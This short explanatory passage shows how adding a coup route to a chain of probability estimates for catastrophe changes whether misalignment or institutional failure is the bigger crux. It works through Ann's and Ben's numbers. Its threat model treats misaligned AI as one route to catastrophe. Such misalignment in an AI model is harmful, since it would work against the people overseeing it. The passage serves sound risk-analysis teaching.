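Adding a separate route can change which crux matters most. Suppose Ann adds a 10% chance of a coup alongside her original chain, based on a 20% chance of a serious attempt and a 50% chance that institutions fail to stop it. If the routes are independent, her total is 28%. Replacing her misalignment estimate with Ben's 5% would lower the total only to 11.8%, because a coup doesn't require misaligned AI. Using his 12% for institutional failure instead would lower it to 7.1%, because that affects both routes. Adding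 the coup therefore makes institutions matter more than misalignment, which was the larger crux in her original chain.
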